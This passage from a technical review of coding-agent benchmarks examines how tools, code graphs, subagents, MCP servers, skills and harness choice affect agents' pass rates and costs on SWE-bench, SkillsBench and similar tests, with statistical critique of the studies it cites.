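| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6 / 45.4 | 37.1 / 43.8 |

Within the Nemotron family, the tools helped the smallest model most and slightly hurt the largest, which also cost 53% less per SWE-bench task with bash alone. When the smallest model had only bash, it kept calling file tools that it had learned to use in training but that the harness no longer offered, and 66% of its Terminal-Bench runs ended that way. Its low score therefore partly reflects a habit from training and doesn't show that it couldn't do the work in a shell.

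Mistral's results show that size isn't the whole explanation. Without the file tools, almost a third of its SWE-bench runs ended before it had edited anything. On Terminal-Bench, where it already did most of its work through bash, it scored higher without them, but there were so few tasks that the difference could be chance. The full set of tools also came with automatic error checks after each edit, so the number of tools is only part of the difference between the two setups.

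Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on two commercial agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Each agent worked with its usual tools, with a shell but no editing tools, or with a single tool for running code. Each agent attempted 100 SWE-bench tasks and 93 computation tasks, three times under each condition. Pass rates differed by less than 3 points. On most tasks, all nine runs either passed or failed together, so the choice of tools rarely changed the outcome.

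Costs varied more. Codex spent about 20% less on the SWE-bench tasks with the single tool than with its usual set, because one script could do the work of several calls. Claude Code wrote 40% more output tokens under the same restriction, partly because it had to write a program for every edit. Developers now often give a model few tools. The harness described in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) contains fifteen tools, but a model typically receives only a shell and an editor, and which editor it receives depends on the model's family.

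### Maps of the code

A code-graph tool indexes a project in advance, recording where each function is defined and which other functions call it. An agent can then look up every caller of a function without searching the files. The information is already in the project, so the tool mainly saves work, although on a large project it might also lead the agent to code it would otherwise miss.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, added a tool called CodeGraph to Claude Code and to Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple agent that works through a shell. They tested four combinations of agent and model on two benchmarks. In seven of the eight cases, the change in pass rate was small enough to be chance. The exception was Qwen-3.5 Plus on SWE-bench Verified, which gained 5.3 points. Its 3.5-point loss on the other benchmark was within the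 range of chance. Costs rose by 8% to 28% in four cases, more than chance would explain, and did not clearly fall in any.

As its designers intended, the tool reduced repeated reading of the same code in Claude Code by more than 75%. But each query returned at least eight times as many tokens as an ordinary search. Claude Code also stopped giving searches to subagents that ran on a cheaper model, so the main model processed that text at three times the price. In half of the Mini-SWE-Agent cases, the agent ran the graph queries in addition to its usual searches.

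In *Codebase-Memory* (2026), an agent running Opus 4.6 with a similar tool answered questions about code in 31 languages using about a tenth of the tokens that a file-reading agent used, though its answers scored only 90% as high. This result probably differs from Hu and colleagues' because the tasks were different. A question such as "what calls this function?" needs one lookup, while an agent fixing a bug has to read the source anyway.

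An agent also has to use a tool to benefit from it. In the experiment described in *CodeCompass* (2026), the agent had instructions in its system prompt to consult a code graph before editing any file, but it never consulted the graph in 58% of trials. Trials in which it used the graph scored 99.5% on average, against 80.2% for the others. Of the 37 trials with the graph, 31 were on tasks with hidden dependencies, where the agent always used it. It never used the graph in the 30 trials on tasks about visible structure. The 19-point difference in scores therefore reflects differences between the tasks as well as the effect of the graph.

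*How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) describes a small pilot in which agents likewise mostly ignored an optional call-graph tool and searched for text with grep, a standard command. The researchers responded by writing the graph's facts into the source files as comments, where the agent came across them in its ordinary searches. The facts then entered the context window without the agent having to decide to call the tool.

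### Parallel subagents

Subagents give an agent more working time and more context windows, but no new kind of action, since each one has the same shell as the main agent. If an agent is limited by its token budget, as in Lin and Xu's second argument, several windows could make a larger job feasible.

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) tested whether subagents help on jobs that take hours in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*. In ProgramBench, an agent receives a program's documentation and a working copy it can run, and must write the source code from scratch. Hidden tests then compare the two programs. On ten of these tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 90.7% of the tests when it worked alone and 95.5% when it could use subagents, which cost 3.1 times as much.

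Most of that gain came from three hard tasks, on which the subagents added 12.6 to 18.6 points. On six others, Opus 5.5 started at most two subagents, and the results with and without them were within 2 points of each other. There was only one run per task in each condition, and in a larger test with GPT-5.6 Sol, two identical runs on the same task differed by about 7 points on average. On a second benchmark, which gives the agent a written specification but no working program, Opus 5.5 did slightly worse with subagents (90.5% against 94.4%) because of a single task.

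Lyu and colleagues then looked for the source of the gain. Single agents often stopped as soon as their own checks passed, while many hidden tests still failed. On sixteen hard tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 8.8 points on average from subagents. A short added instruction, to try out the whole of the original program before writing any code and to check every recorded behaviour before finishing, gained 6.7 points without them. Subagents nearly quadrupled the cost, and the instruction raised it by half. (A few tasks account for most of the instruction's effect, as the median gain was only 1.3 points.)

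So most of that average gain came from checks the model could have run alone, which is what the context-only view would predict. The gain also shrank as models improved. GPT-6.1 Sol, two generations later, worked longer before stopping, and subagents added only 2.8 points on the same hard tasks.

Separate context windows did help in very long runs. After a single agent had worked for 8 to 12 hours, Lyu and colleagues either let it continue or restarted it on the same code with an empty conversation. The fresh sessions made faster progress in the first hour in every comparison. A user can get that benefit without subagents by opening a new session. On one task, writing a program that displays differences between files, GPT-5.6 Sol with subagents stayed ahead of every single-agent run at equal cost. The single agent put all 7,728 lines of its program in one file, while the subagents spread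 their code over 22, which may explain the subagents' lead.

### When MCP tools lower the score

The gap in Lin and Xu's proof means it does not rule out harmful tools, and in *Help or Hurdle?*, Song, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found some. They connected six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 4, to 30 sets of MCP tools for searching the web, Wikipedia, Stack Overflow and similar sources. Across reading, reasoning and programming tests, scores fell by 9.5% on average. They report a 17.0% fall on programming tests, but the scores they list average about 81% without the tools and 70% with them, a fall of 11 points, or 14%.

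The programming tests were short, self-contained Python exercises that most of the models could already solve. The prompts told the models to use the tools, and Song and colleagues counted only the attempts in which the models used them. The result applies to searching for help with a problem that doesn't need it, and has little bearing on an agent that needs a company's private documentation. Still, it clearly shows that having tools can make a model less likely to give answers it could give unaided. Results varied widely between models. GPT-4 improved slightly on the programming tests, while Qwen-2.5 fell from 79% to 38% on one of them.

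Unneeded tools seem to hurt recent models' performance less. In Mak and colleagues' experiment, adding 60 typed tools to bash lowered Opus 4.8's score by about 2 points, well within the margin of error. But the agent used more than twice as many tokens per task, 569,000 compared with 264,000.

Some of the tokens that MCP tools use go to their descriptions. The GitHub server in Alier Forment and colleagues' experiment publishes 44 tools, each with a name, an explanation and a list of inputs. A model retains nothing between requests, so a harness that loads the whole list has to send it every time. If the descriptions took 10,000 tokens, the model would process 200,000 tokens of descriptions over twenty requests, and the descriptions would fill 10,000 tokens of its context window throughout. A command-line program avoids most of this overhead if the model learned its commands in training. Providers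 charge less for text they have recently processed, which lowers the price of resending the descriptions but doesn't free any space in the window.

Published estimates of the extra cost of using MCP instead of the command line range from about 3 to 35 times. Alier Forment and colleagues made thirteen paired comparisons and found cost ratios from 0.43 to 29, so no single figure describes the protocol's cost. The ratios varied partly because agents often ignored the interface they were supposed to use. Failures were equally common with both interfaces, but they wasted 12.9% of all spending with MCP, compared with 2.2% with the command line.

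Harness developers have found ways to reduce the number of tokens that tools use. Claude Code loads only the names of MCP tools at first and fetches a full description when the model needs it. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) lists several related methods, including a search that selects relevant tools for each request. In another, often called code mode, the model writes a program that calls the tools, and only the program's final output enters the context window. Mak and colleagues' restricted programs, which worked this way, cut Opus 4.8's token use by 57% compared with calling the same typed tools one at a time, and its score rose by 8 points. GPT-5.5 used 48% fewer tokens, and its score didn't change.

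## The case that ability belongs to the model and its software together

Letting agents write programs that call tools helped Opus 4.8 but not GPT-5.5, although both models had the same tools. On the third view, such differences are expected because an add-on's effect depends on the model and harness it joins. A score therefore applies to a configuration of one model in one harness with fixed settings. Anthropic describes testing an agent as testing "the harness and the model working together", and Lewis (2026) recommends in *Same Model, Different Harness* that evaluators treat the pair as the system under test.

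Few people would dispute that an agent's score depends on both the model and its software. The controversial claim is that its ability belongs to the two together, so that nobody can credit a share of the agent's success to the model alone.

### The same skills in nine configurations

In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave the same skills to three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B) in three harnesses (Codex, OpenClaw and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent). They used 87 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark that supplies each task with one to seven skills and a program that checks the result. The tasks span eight fields and only some involve programming; SWE-Skills-Bench found more limited gains from skills on ordinary software repositories. Each configuration attempted each task three times with the skills and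 three times without, starting afresh every time.

| Configuration | Without skills (%) | With skills (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 42.15 | 54.02 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw | 30.65 | 47.89 | 17.2 |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenCode | 24.14 | 43.68 | 19.5 |
| DeepSeek in Codex | 34.10 | 44.44 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek in OpenClaw | 35.63 | 50.19 | 14.6 |
| DeepSeek in OpenCode | 36.40 | 48.28 | 11.9 |
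| Qwen in Codex | 2.30 | 6.90 | 4.6 |
| Qwen in OpenClaw | 3.45 | 17.24 | 13.8 |
| Qwen in OpenCode | 13.41 | 24.52 | 11.1 |

Skills raised the pass rate in every case, but the gain ranged from 4.6 to 19.5 percentage points. The agents had explicit instructions to use the skills, so ordinary users may see smaller gains.

GPT-5.5 gained more points than Qwen in every harness, which fits the idea that a skill draws on abilities the model already has. Qwen's smaller gains aren't explained by its low starting scores, because in OpenCode GPT-5.5 started 12 points below DeepSeek and still gained more. In relative terms, though, Qwen improved more in Codex, where its pass rate tripled while GPT-5.5's rose by little more than a quarter.

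On 32 of the 87 tasks (37%), the skills helped some configurations and hurt others. One of these tasks, exam-block-sequencing, requires an exam schedule and allows several methods. The supplied skills favour integer programming, which means writing the problem as equations over whole numbers and passing it to a solver. DeepSeek in Codex passed all three runs without the skills but ran out of time in all three with them. In at least one of the successful runs, it started with a rough solution and improved it through small changes. In one of the failed runs, it left some coefficients out of its equations, corrected the mistake, and then kept debugging the search until the time limit.

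GPT-5.5 passed all three runs with the same skills in the same harness. In one run its solver was cut off too, but GPT-5.5 switched from the method the skills recommended to a simpler one that the task allowed, kept a workable schedule and checked the files before finishing. The other model did not, and perhaps could not, abandon the recommended method when it failed.

The 37% figure is weaker evidence than this case. If every configuration solved a task half the time, with or without skills, then over three runs with skills and three without, a configuration's two pass rates would differ by chance 69% of the time. Across nine configurations, the task would show at least one gain and one loss about 95% of the time. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that with three runs, results for single tasks are sensitive to chance. Chance alone probably explains some of the 32 mixed tasks, perhaps many.

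In a second experiment, Cheng and colleagues replaced the supplied skills on 23 tasks with published ones that a model had ranked by relevance. The top-ranked skill raised GPT-5.5's pass rate in Codex from 36% to 42% and lowered Qwen's in OpenCode from 17% to 14%. The drop is only two runs out of 69, which is weak evidence that the skill hurt Qwen, but Qwen did not improve as GPT-5.5 did.

Agents also did better when given a plan for combining skills. For the 41 tasks with three or more skills, the researchers wrote out which skill should produce each intermediate file and which later step needed it. Compared with supplying the same skills without a plan, this added 6.5 points for GPT-5.5 in Codex, 11.4 for DeepSeek in OpenClaw and 6.5 for Qwen in OpenCode.

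### Dividing one gain between two causes

Suppose a team runs GPT-5.5 in OpenCode without skills and solves 24.14% of these tasks, then switches to Codex, installs the skills, and solves 54.02%. Because the team changed both the software and the skills, these two results alone don't show how much of the 29.88-point rise comes from the skills.

How much each change adds depends on which one the team makes first. If it installs the skills in OpenCode first, the pass rate goes to 43.68%, and the move to Codex adds the rest of the gain. If it moves to Codex first, the pass rate goes to 42.15%, and the skills add the rest.

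| Order of changes | Points credited to skills | Points credited to the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Skills, then Codex | 19.54 | 10.34 |
| Codex, then skills | 11.87 | 18.01 |

Both rows add up to 29.88, and neither contains a mistake. If the effects simply added, the skills would contribute the same number of points in either harness and the two rows would match. In fact, each change made alone adds so much that the two together ought to add 37.55 points. They add 7.67 fewer:

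54.02 − 43.68 − 42.15 + 24.14 = −7.67.

Statisticians call this remainder an interaction. Suppose, for example, that an agent fails a task in OpenCode without skills, but passes if it is given the skills or moved to Codex. Whichever change is made first gets the credit, and the other gets none. More data about the task wouldn't show how to divide the credit, because everything relevant is already known.

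The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, can still divide the gain between the skills and the harness. It averages over the possible orders of adding them and gives the skills 15.7 points and the harness 14.2. This is a reasonable convention, but installing the skills would not change any user's pass rate by 15.7 points. An estimate is more useful when it specifies the starting harness. A team that already uses Codex can expect about 12 points from the skills, and one that uses OpenCode about 20.

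The interaction also appears when results are measured as odds (successes divided by failures). The skills multiply GPT-5.5's odds by 2.4 in OpenCode and by 1.6 in Codex. With three runs on 87 tasks, chance could easily shift each of the four pass rates by 2 or 3 points, so the true interaction might be much smaller or larger than 7.67 points.

The problem is worse for the model and the harness than for the harness and the skills. A team can run GPT-5.5 without skills, but a coding agent needs both a model and a harness, and scores zero if either is missing. If we start from nothing and add one part at a time, the part added last gets credit for the whole 54%, so this method doesn't show the model's share. We can instead measure the effect of exchanging one model for another, or one harness for another.

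### What a public leaderboard adds

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues made such comparisons in *Just a Wrapper?* using results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which records accuracy and cost for 18 models on tests of programming, web browsing and scientific work. HAL usually runs each model in both a general-purpose harness and one made for the benchmark.

One study first predicted each agent's accuracy from the benchmark and the price of the run, which together explained about 52% of the variance. It then added the identity of either the model or the harness. Adding the harness improved the prediction more than adding the model.

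This finding is less striking than it sounds, because stronger models usually cost more to run, so holding price constant probably removes part of the difference between models. Most of the harnesses appear on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate the harness's effect from the benchmark's. Most comparisons are with HAL's own general-purpose harness, and a weaker or stronger baseline would have changed the results. Gundlach and colleagues call the work a first pass, and had Claude Opus carry out and review the data analysis under their guidance. Their regression gives each harness a single fixed effect, the same for every model, so it can show that harnesses matter a great deal but not that their effect depends on the model.

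Their comparisons of individual models are more direct evidence. A self-debugging harness for scientific programming made every model on its benchmark cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, changing the harness improved some models and harmed others. Gundlach and colleagues measured how much of the models' ranking stayed the same using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order and −1 if every pair swaps. For GAIA, τ was 0.17, so a pair kept its order with probability (1 + 0.17)/2, or about 58%, compared with 50% by chance. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the ranking mostly stayed the same.

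The correlation was negative on CORE-Bench, where an agent gets the code and data from a scientific paper and must reproduce specific results. The benchmark's developers, who also run HAL, had reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in their own harness, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini then told them that the same model did far better in a harness built on Claude Code. They checked his results and published the comparison in December 2025 as *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

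In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 scored 78%. Its score rose again to 95% because the developers corrected the grading of eight tasks and removed one that had become impossible, not because of the harness. Claude Code also raised Sonnet 4.5 from 44% to 62% and Sonnet 4 from 33% to 47%. Opus 4.1 had the best score of the four in CORE-Agent, 51%, but scored almost 10 points lower in Claude Code, where it came last.

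The benchmark has only about 40 tasks, since the two that Opus 4.5 still failed make up about 5% of it. A 10-point drop is therefore about four tasks and could be partly luck, but the 36-point rise is much too large to be explained by luck. Anyone who saw only the CORE-Agent results would have concluded that Opus 4.5 was worse at this work than its predecessor.

The developers weren't sure of the cause. They suggested that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions might help weaker models and hinder stronger ones, or that Anthropic had tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code.

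### Models trained inside a harness

Developers can tune a model to a harness by training it there. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a version of this based on reinforcement learning, which makes the kinds of output that led to success more likely. At each step t, the harness H turns the current state of the project and conversation, s_t, into the text that the model receives:

c_t = H(s_t).

The harness acts on the model's output, which produces the next state, s_{t+1}. At the end, a program tests the finished code and assigns a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights but not the harness. Because every input the model learned from had passed through the harness, the weights come to reflect its tools, prompts and usual behavior.

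Gabriel Chua of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), says that Codex models "are trained in the presence of the harness" and learn to work with its tools, loop and compaction. Cursor, whose coding agent runs other companies' models, adapts its harness to the model instead. It adds instructions and tools similar to those the model saw in training, because models tend to use familiar patterns.

A model trained in one harness may learn to solve tasks only as that harness presents them. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives the example of a model that relies on cues from its training harness for when to reflect and stop, and then fails to plan in a harness without those cues.

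Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, measured how much a model's performance drops when it is moved to a different harness. In several harnesses, they ran four open models that other groups had fine-tuned for coding and the two models those groups had started from. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, with each starting model above the models fine-tuned from it. The developers of the Nebius and SWE-Lego models had collected their training data in OpenHands, an open-source harness.

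| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | Mini-SWE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B (starting model) | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius 30B | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-32B (starting model) | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego 32B | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA 32B | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 32B | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |

The Nebius model lost 29 points going from OpenHands to Mini-SWE-Agent, which Thangarajah and colleagues call a collapse. Two other falls in the table are larger. SWE-Lego lost 44 points in OpenCode because it wrote its tool requests in a format that OpenCode couldn't read, so most of its runs contained no usable action. Nex-N1 lost 35 points in Mini-SWE-Agent even though its developers had trained it on a mixture of formats.

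Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the divergence, since the starting models' scores vary over a smaller range. The range is smaller in percentage points, but fine-tuning explains only part of the divergence. Qwen3-32B fell from 29.0% to 8.0% without any of this fine-tuning, a larger proportional loss than the Nebius model's. Some harnesses are harder for models of this size. Thangarajah and colleagues also used OpenHands scores that others had reported for Qwen3-30B and the four fine-tuned models, and ran the remaining tests themselves.

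The paper's own training experiment isolates the effect better. The researchers trained another model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on 576 successful Claude Code runs, each containing a plan and its execution. The model's pass rate in Claude Code rose from 42.8% to 52.8%, but the same trained model improved by only 1.6 points in OpenCode and 3.8 in Mini-SWE-Agent. So the benefit of training, which people usually credit to the model, can depend on the harness as much as a skill's benefit does.

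One remedy is to train a model in many harnesses. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) recommends small harnesses built for training, because commercial ones contain many instructions that the reward doesn't measure, and the model may learn to ignore them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model trained across several harnesses. In eight harness set-ups, it solved between 65.5% and 74.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. Its scores varied far less than those of the fine-tuned models above, and rerunning the same set-up might produce some of the remaining variation.

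Results with a much smaller model were less encouraging. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, trained Qwen3-8B on recorded runs from four harnesses. It gained less than 1 point on average in those four and showed no detectable gain in a fifth. Average pass rates ranged from 2.1% in one harness to 9.3% in another, while the six versions of the model that Le and colleagues compared differed by only 0.9 points. (All six were versions of one small model, so this doesn't show that harnesses matter more than the choice between, say, GPT-5.5 and Qwen.)

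### If models can be ranked across harnesses

Qwen came last in all three of Cheng and colleagues' harnesses, with and without skills. If a model does worse than its rivals in every harness, the natural explanation is something about the model. Defenders of the context-only view can use this result against the claim that ability always belongs to the model and its software together.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, provide the best evidence for it. They borrowed a method that examiners use to separate the ability of students from the difficulty of questions. Each model m gets one ability score, θ_m, each harness s gets another, θ_s, and each task j gets a difficulty, β_j. The predicted chance of success is

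P(success) = σ(θ_m + θ_s − β_j),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a model scores 1.0, a harness 0.5 and a task 1.5, the sum is zero and the chance is 50%. The formula has no term for how well a particular model suits a particular harness.

The formula then predicted results for pairings that weren't used to fit it, using only its separate ability estimates for each model and each harness. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. On SWE-bench Verified, a forecast based only on how often other agents solved each task scored 0.852. The formula scored 0.930, and a version fitted with the results included scored 0.949. Adding the two abilities together therefore captured about 80% of the possible improvement over the first forecast, and nearly 90% on Terminal-Bench.

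Add-ons can also help with harnesses and models other than the ones they were developed for. In *Hierarchical Skill Evolution for Coding Agent* (2026), packs of skills developed in one harness and moved unchanged to another raised pass rates in all four tests, by 3.1 to 7.3 points. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), an automatic process tuned a harness for one setting of GPT-5.4. The same harness also improved results at the model's other settings and with models from other companies, though by different amounts.

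These results rule out an extreme version of the third view, that nothing learned about a model in one harness applies in another. Even the fine-tuned models that did much worse after switching harnesses still beat the models they were trained from in every harness, except where OpenCode couldn't parse SWE-Lego's requests.

But Ge and colleagues' formula adds the two abilities, which implies that any two models must keep the same order in every harness. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek did not, since without skills GPT-5.5 led by 8 points in Codex and trailed by 12 in OpenCode. A formula can miss such reversals and still predict most results well, because most pairs of models on a public leaderboard are probably further apart than these two. Ranking the models by their best results puts GPT-5.5 ahead by 54.0% to 50.2%, but a new harness could change that order.

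The same kind of reversal appears in narrower traits, such as how well a model handles rewritten code. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) describes tests in which researchers rewrote programs without changing what the programs do. On one benchmark, Claude Opus's score fell 6.7 points in Mini-SWE-Agent, the largest drop in the study, but in OpenCode it fell less than any other model's. The samples were small, and no pairing of model and harness showed a significant drop on both benchmarks.

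Adding 1 to every model's score, θ_m, and subtracting 1 from every harness's score would leave the formula's predictions unchanged. The data therefore determine the differences between models but not how much ability any one of them has on its own. On this evidence, the ability that belongs to a model is an advantage over other models that holds across a given range of harnesses. Ge and colleagues warn that even this advantage may become less stable as developers train more models alongside specialised harnesses.

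## Whether skills raise success on programming tasks

Skills raised the pass rate in all nine configurations that Cheng and colleagues tested, but their tasks came from SkillsBench, in which software engineering is only one of eight fields. Two benchmarks from 2026 tested skills on a larger scale, with very different results. Skills added 16.6 points to the average pass rate on SkillsBench, but 0.3 points to the average pass ratio (the share of automatic checks that a solution passes) on SWE-Skills-Bench, which contains only software engineering tasks.

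### SkillsBench

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 400 candidate tasks from 142 contributors and kept 87. A specialist working without AI would need at least an hour for each of 81 of these tasks.

A skill that contained the answer would spoil the comparison, so contributors had to draw their skills from public repositories or their own professional experience. An automated reviewer searched each skill for the task's file names, constants, expected outputs and command sequences, and the maintainers rejected any task that failed this check.

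Each agent attempted each task three times with the skills installed and three times without. The instructions never named a skill, so the agent had to recognize a relevant one from its description. Agents opened one in 46% of runs with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and in 99% with GPT-5.5 in Codex.

In the first version of the benchmark (February 2026), skills raised the average pass rate across seven configurations from 24.3% to 40.6%, but by only 4.5 percentage points in software engineering. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on skills, cautions that differences between fields may come from how contributors built the tasks, how strict the tests were and how well written the skills were.

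The latest version covers 18 configurations. The table shows eleven of them and the average of all 18.

| Configuration | Without skills (%) | With skills (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in OpenHands | 51.5 | 67.3 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8 | 66.5 | 19.7 |
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0 | 61.2 | 18.2 |
| Opus 4.7 in OpenHands | 42.1 | 53.1 | 11.1 |
| Opus 4.8 in OpenHands | 45.7 | 54.1 | 8.4 |
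| GLM 5.1 in OpenHands | 32.7 | 58.4 | 25.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 in OpenHands | 33.4 | 54.0 | 20.6 |
| MiniMax M3 in OpenHands | 29.7 | 53.0 | 23.3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 in OpenHands | 18.1 | 34.9 | 16.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini in OpenHands | 29.9 | 41.4 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in OpenHands | 16.0 | 20.1 | 4.1 |
| Average of all 18 | 33.9 | 50.5 | 16.6 |

All 18 configurations improved with skills. This is weaker evidence than 18 independent confirmations, because every configuration used the same 87 tasks and the same skills. The share of runs that solved the task completely rose from 31.3% to 47.7%, so the few runs that earned partial credit hardly affect the conclusion.

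In software engineering, skills raised the average pass rate from 37.6% to 49.2%, a gain of 11.6 points. Only mathematics gained less, and natural science gained 28.8 points. Half of the software engineering gain came from one of the 16 tasks, llm-prefix-cache-replay, where skills raised the pass rate from 1.9% to 94.4%. The other 15 tasks gained 6.2 points on average.

### SWE-Skills-Bench

For *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with skills rather than tasks. They chose 98 public software engineering skills and matched each with a real GitHub repository. A model then read each skill and wrote ten requirements for changes to the repository, each meant to exercise a different part of the skill. The researchers used another prompt to turn the requirements into tests.

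Agents in four configurations attempted every requirement once with the skill and once without, which gives 98 × 10 × 4 = 3,920 pairs of runs. In the runs with a skill, a command at the start of the prompt loaded the whole document, so a weak result can't be due to agents never opening the skill.

| Configuration | Pass ratio without skill (%) | Pass ratio with skill (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
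| GPT-5.4-mini in Codex | 75.98 | 76.74 | +0.76 |
| Kimi K2.6 in Codex | 77.60 | 77.32 | −0.29 |
| Kimi K2.6 in Claude Code | 78.53 | 79.18 | +0.64 |
| Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 74.24 | 74.50 | +0.26 |
| All pairs | 76.59 | 76.93 | +0.34 |

In 69.2% of pairs, the skill made no difference to the test results. The pass ratio rose by at least 50 points in 122 pairs and fell by at least 50 points in 118.

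Given how much results vary across the 98 skills, chance could shift the overall change of 0.34 points by about 0.8 points either way. An average gain of even 2 points is therefore very unlikely on requirements like these.

### Six significant results out of 98

To classify individual skills, Han and colleagues averaged the change in pass ratio over the four configurations for each of a skill's ten requirements. If the skill has no effect, each change is as likely to be positive as negative. There are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to assign signs to the ten changes, and the p-value is the share of these whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

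By this test, at the usual 5% level, four skills helped, two did harm and 92 had no significant effect. But even if none of the 98 skills had any effect, 98 tests at that level would produce up to 0.05 × 98 = 4.9 significant results on average, only slightly fewer than the six found here.

Han and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests they ran. They got the same six skills when they repeated the analysis with two other statistical methods, but those results are also uncorrected.

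The strictest common correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, here 98, so a skill would need a p-value below about 0.0005 to pass. Ten requirements can't produce a p-value below 2/1,024, about 0.002, so no skill could have passed, however much it helped.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Here it would require at least four skills for which all ten requirements improved or all ten worsened. The most helpful skill improved nine requirements and the two harmful ones worsened eight and seven, so at most three of the six skills can meet that condition. None of the six therefore has a significant effect after this correction either.

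The expected number of false positives is probably below 4.9, which counts in the six skills' favour. The test can't reach significance unless at least six of the ten requirements changed, and for some skills fewer did. Han and colleagues also tested every skill within each configuration. Up to 20 false positives would be expected from those 392 tests, but only six of the tests were significant. This shows that the test is cautious, but not how cautious it is in the main analysis, because exact ties are more common within a single configuration than in the averages.

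Consistency across configurations is a better guide than the p-values.

| Skill | GPT-5.4-mini, Codex | Kimi K2.6, Codex | Kimi K2.6, Claude Code | Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| viper-configuration | +10.3 | +17.3 | +21.1 | +22.0 | +17.7 |
| go-testify-patterns | 0.0 | +2.2 | +9.3 | +8.1 | +4.9 |
| junit5-testing | +2.6 | +0.8 | +1.7 | +10.5 | +3.9 |
| fastapi-patterns | +10.3 | −0.7 | +3.9 | −0.6 | +3.2 |
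| grafana-dashboards | +0.4 | −8.6 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −3.0 |
| asyncio-patterns | −16.3 | −18.6 | −16.1 | −16.8 | −17.0 |

The effects of viper-configuration and asyncio-patterns are probably real, because they are large and appear in four separate sets of runs, which chance would rarely produce. The other four effects are small and come mostly from one or two configurations, so they may well be due to chance.

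The remaining 92 skills may still have an effect. With ten requirements and one run each with and without the skill, the test misses many real effects. The skill vitest-unit-testing gained 10.1 points overall, more than three of the four skills classed as helpful, but the gain was not statistically significant. Han and colleagues define their label "Ineffective" as meaning only that they detected no effect.

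Han and colleagues also conclude that a skill's value depends on the configuration, which may be right, but their evidence is weak. They found that a skill's results in one configuration barely predict its results in another (the correlations lie between −0.11 and 0.21). With Kimi K2.6, 40 of the 98 skills helped in one harness and hurt in the other. But if the skills did nothing and all the changes were noise, the correlations would also be near zero, and close to half of the skills would change sign. Rerunning the same configuration would have shown how much of the variation is noise, and they list repeated runs as future work.

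### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Differences between the models don't explain why skills helped more on SkillsBench than on SWE-Skills-Bench, because two models were tested on both. With skills, GPT-5.4 Mini gained 11.5 points on SkillsBench and 0.8 on SWE-Skills-Bench. Kimi K2.6 gained 20.6 points on SkillsBench, while on SWE-Skills-Bench it lost 0.3 in one harness and gained 0.6 in the other. The harnesses also differed, with OpenHands used on SkillsBench and Codex and Claude Code on SWE-Skills-Bench. But when GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were tested on SkillsBench, they gained more in Codex and Claude Code than in OpenHands.

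The choice of field explains part of the gap. The SkillsBench gain is 16.6 points across all fields, 11.6 in software engineering alone, and 6.2 in software engineering without the one exceptional task.

Agents on SWE-Skills-Bench also had less room to improve, since they started at 76.6% instead of 33.9%. Li and colleagues measure gains relative to the remaining room:

g = (score with skills − score without) / (100% − score without).

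On SkillsBench, skills closed an average of 25.5% of the gap between the score without skills and a perfect score. On SWE-Skills-Bench they closed about 1.5%, raising the average by 0.34 points out of a possible 23.41. Closing a quarter of the gap would have raised it by about 6 points. The comparison is rough, because one benchmark mostly counts tasks solved and the other counts checks passed. But in 1,398 pairs of runs on SWE-Skills-Bench, the runs with and without a skill passed exactly the same checks and failed at least one, so the skills could have improved those results but didn't.

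A bigger difference, I think it fair to say of any such comparison, lies in how much the task itself tells the agent.

SWE-Skills-Bench generated its task requirements with a prompt that called for documents a developer could complete "without hidden knowledge". One sample requirement, for extending PyTorch's support for unsigned integers, lists the four files to change, the operators to cover, the rules for mixed types and the edge cases to test. The prompt forbade copying the skill's methods into the requirement, but requirements this detailed leave little for a skill to add.

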